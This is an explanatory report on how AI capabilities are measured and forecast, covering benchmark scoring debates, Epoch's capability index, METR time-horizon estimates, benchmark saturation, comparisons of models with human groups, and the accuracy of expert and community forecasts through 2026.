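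Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases appeared under one of two scoring methods that give no partial credit. When they instead counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

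They also tested small models on many more questions and found that their accuracy was above zero. In the ten-part example, a model with 0.50 accuracy per part answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. Finally, they chose a score strict enough to make ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

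Both papers can be right. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the jump in usefulness is real. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that someone tracking a finer measure might predict the jump, but they chose their measures after the jumps had happened. Strict scoring doesn't explain every jump, because Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their training error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores.

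Forecasting scores on particular tasks remains difficult. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier results and found that a simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the setup could change the trend completely. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found one cause of this difficulty in multiple-choice tests. A model may become more confident in the right answer but still choose a wrong one if its confidence in the wrong answer grows faster. Forecasters therefore have to predict the model's confidence in both right and wrong answers to predict its score.

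Epoch AI uses a different approach, which estimates a model's general capability from its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on one benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and the first version of ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 15 points a year, that rise takes more than two years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI, so the same steady progress looks more sudden on ARC-AGI.

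The formula is most useful after several models have scored between 0% and 100%. When every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the results don't show how far away a good score is or how steeply scores will rise.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR's researchers record or estimate how long skilled people take on each task, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve of how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, or that it can do two hours of any job.

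METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its method, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%.

By May the best models could complete most of METR's longest tasks. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its measurements above that length were unreliable. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, researchers have to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. Adding longer tasks is expensive because researchers have to pay experts to spend days on each one, unless they estimate the time instead.

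METR published new results on November 20. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, with estimated human completion times, and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

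These second-hand figures fit the earlier ones. Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 40 hours takes about 3.5 doublings. Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, so that is one doubling every 3.7 months. But the two measurements used different tasks, so this is only a rough check.

### Scores on the hardest tests

Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks reach their maximum within one to three years, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using the formula above. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 174 doesn't mean 16% more capability than 150.

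The best ECI score has grown faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and puts the acceleration at about 90%. Another Epoch AI table shows the record rising from 150 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9. At 15 points a year, the record would have been about 169 by then, so the new model was about four months ahead of that trend. They caution that this is one data point.

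Epoch also changed its method that month. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that the new version estimates uncertainty better. It calculates the probability of each possible score, so Epoch can now say there is a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

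Comparing scores from before and after the change can still mislead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 under the old method, while the November newsletter gave it 169. Comparing Fable 5.2 with the old figure would make its lead over Astra look like eight points instead of five.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out another weakness. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters 99.9% instead. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. The choice of replacement value has much less effect on a model's final score, which combines many results, but it matters more as models reach 100% on more benchmarks.

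AI systems saturated some of the hardest benchmarks within about a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains mathematics problems that would challenge specialists. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version (97.6%). It later solved the remaining one, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

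ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 and 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for Astra in September, but that result used OpenAI's own software for managing what the model remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare companies.

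The same model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% after a change to the software around it. This is relevant to Grace's reply about broken designs, because at least on this test the best AI system did have unused ability that developers could quickly unlock.

### "Human level" is not one point

AI systems that outperform people on these tests still aren't as good as people at most work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

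*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. METR's new open-ended tasks gave a similar result. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

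Part of the reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning more easily for tasks where a computer can check the result, such as writing a proof or a program, than for choosing a research direction. AI systems are also weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and AI systems struggled to improve by playing it again.

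*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to place people and models on the same scales. It divided people into nine groups, from average humans to committees of experts, and treated each group as if it were another test-taker. One scale couldn't represent them all. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles but near chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The analysis therefore gave each test-taker four abilities. Its results for three of them, as of late August 2026, were:

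| Ability | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Long tasks on a computer | About level with skilled non-experts | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts | Above experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |

The fourth ability, answering older sets of general questions, is hard to interpret because nobody has run those tests on the newest models.

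By this analysis, every model since 2023 has outperformed the human groups in scientific knowledge, so the date at which AI reaches "expert level" ranges from 2023 or earlier to 2027, depending on the ability. The earliest date mainly reflects how much models can recall. On one chemistry test, the best model answered 81% of the questions correctly and experts answered 43%, but this does not mean that the model is nearly twice as good at chemistry research.

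The unevenness is much more certain than the details. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the human groups' results on long tasks come from a handful of measurements. In four of the analysis's ten runs, models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

Models are uneven even on closely related skills. Lee calculated separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. At a rate of 15 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress.

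### How well people predicted benchmarks

Cotra's brain-based forecast was too late, and so were the forecasts of many people who didn't rely on biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored some of the predictions from its 2022 tournament. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had given AI's result on a widely used mathematics test a 9.3% chance, and experts 21.4%.

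In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute similarly found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

People who follow AI closely have made more accurate short-term forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the 421 expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

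| Question | When forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
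| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks and too low on two others. On Cybench, some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The forecasts were too high on software repairs, but this may reflect flaws in the test more than the limits of AI. The review estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty. OpenAI then examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them could reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, less than the median forecast. However, some models had seen problems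 from the test during training, which may have helped them pass even the faulty ones.

The forecasters made their largest error on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the fastest growth that many of them assumed would have led to a forecast of only $19 billion. They expected rapid progress but underestimated how much customers would pay for it, and they overestimated how much the public would worry.

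They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, with medians of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose. The Brier score, the usual measure for such forecasts, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The medians scored (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, but three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

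People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but neither group was clearly more accurate overall. A year of benchmark scores therefore did little to settle which group was right about the longer term. According to the review, benchmarks tend to have clean tasks and quick feedback, unlike most real research.

### Where progress was slower than forecast, and where it was faster

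*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described automated AI research leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. It also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, which AI systems passed by December.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's assessment of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until around March 2028. Many readers had dismissed the scenario as extreme. It did overestimate the speed of progress on these measures, but by much less than the superforecasters had underestimated it.

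Evidence from November 2026 points to a faster pace. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very unsure of that figure.

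The report surprised many forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi also puts the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. The bottom of METR's range, 1.3, would have been much less surprising. METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

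In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on work inside other companies. He argues that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart implied. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because it hadn't published comparable figures.

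His evidence is closer to actual work than a benchmark is. But employees choose which jobs to give an AI system, and if they give it messier ones as it improves, its success rate may rise slowly even while its ability grows quickly. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed, but they leave out the messy ones.

Naam also writes that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks by 2027 that take people years. METR's trend would have to speed up for that to happen. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the end of 2027.

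Past data are weak evidence of how time horizons will grow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of curve to the time horizons and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. One reply argues that data going back to 2019 favor steady doubling or slightly faster growth. Suppose one forecaster expects a doubling every four months, and another expects the first doubling to take four months and each later one to take 10% less time than the last. After a year, the first predicts an 8-fold increase and the second about a 10-fold one, a difference METR could hardly detect. After three years, the first predicts a 512-fold increase and the second nearly a 4-million-fold one.
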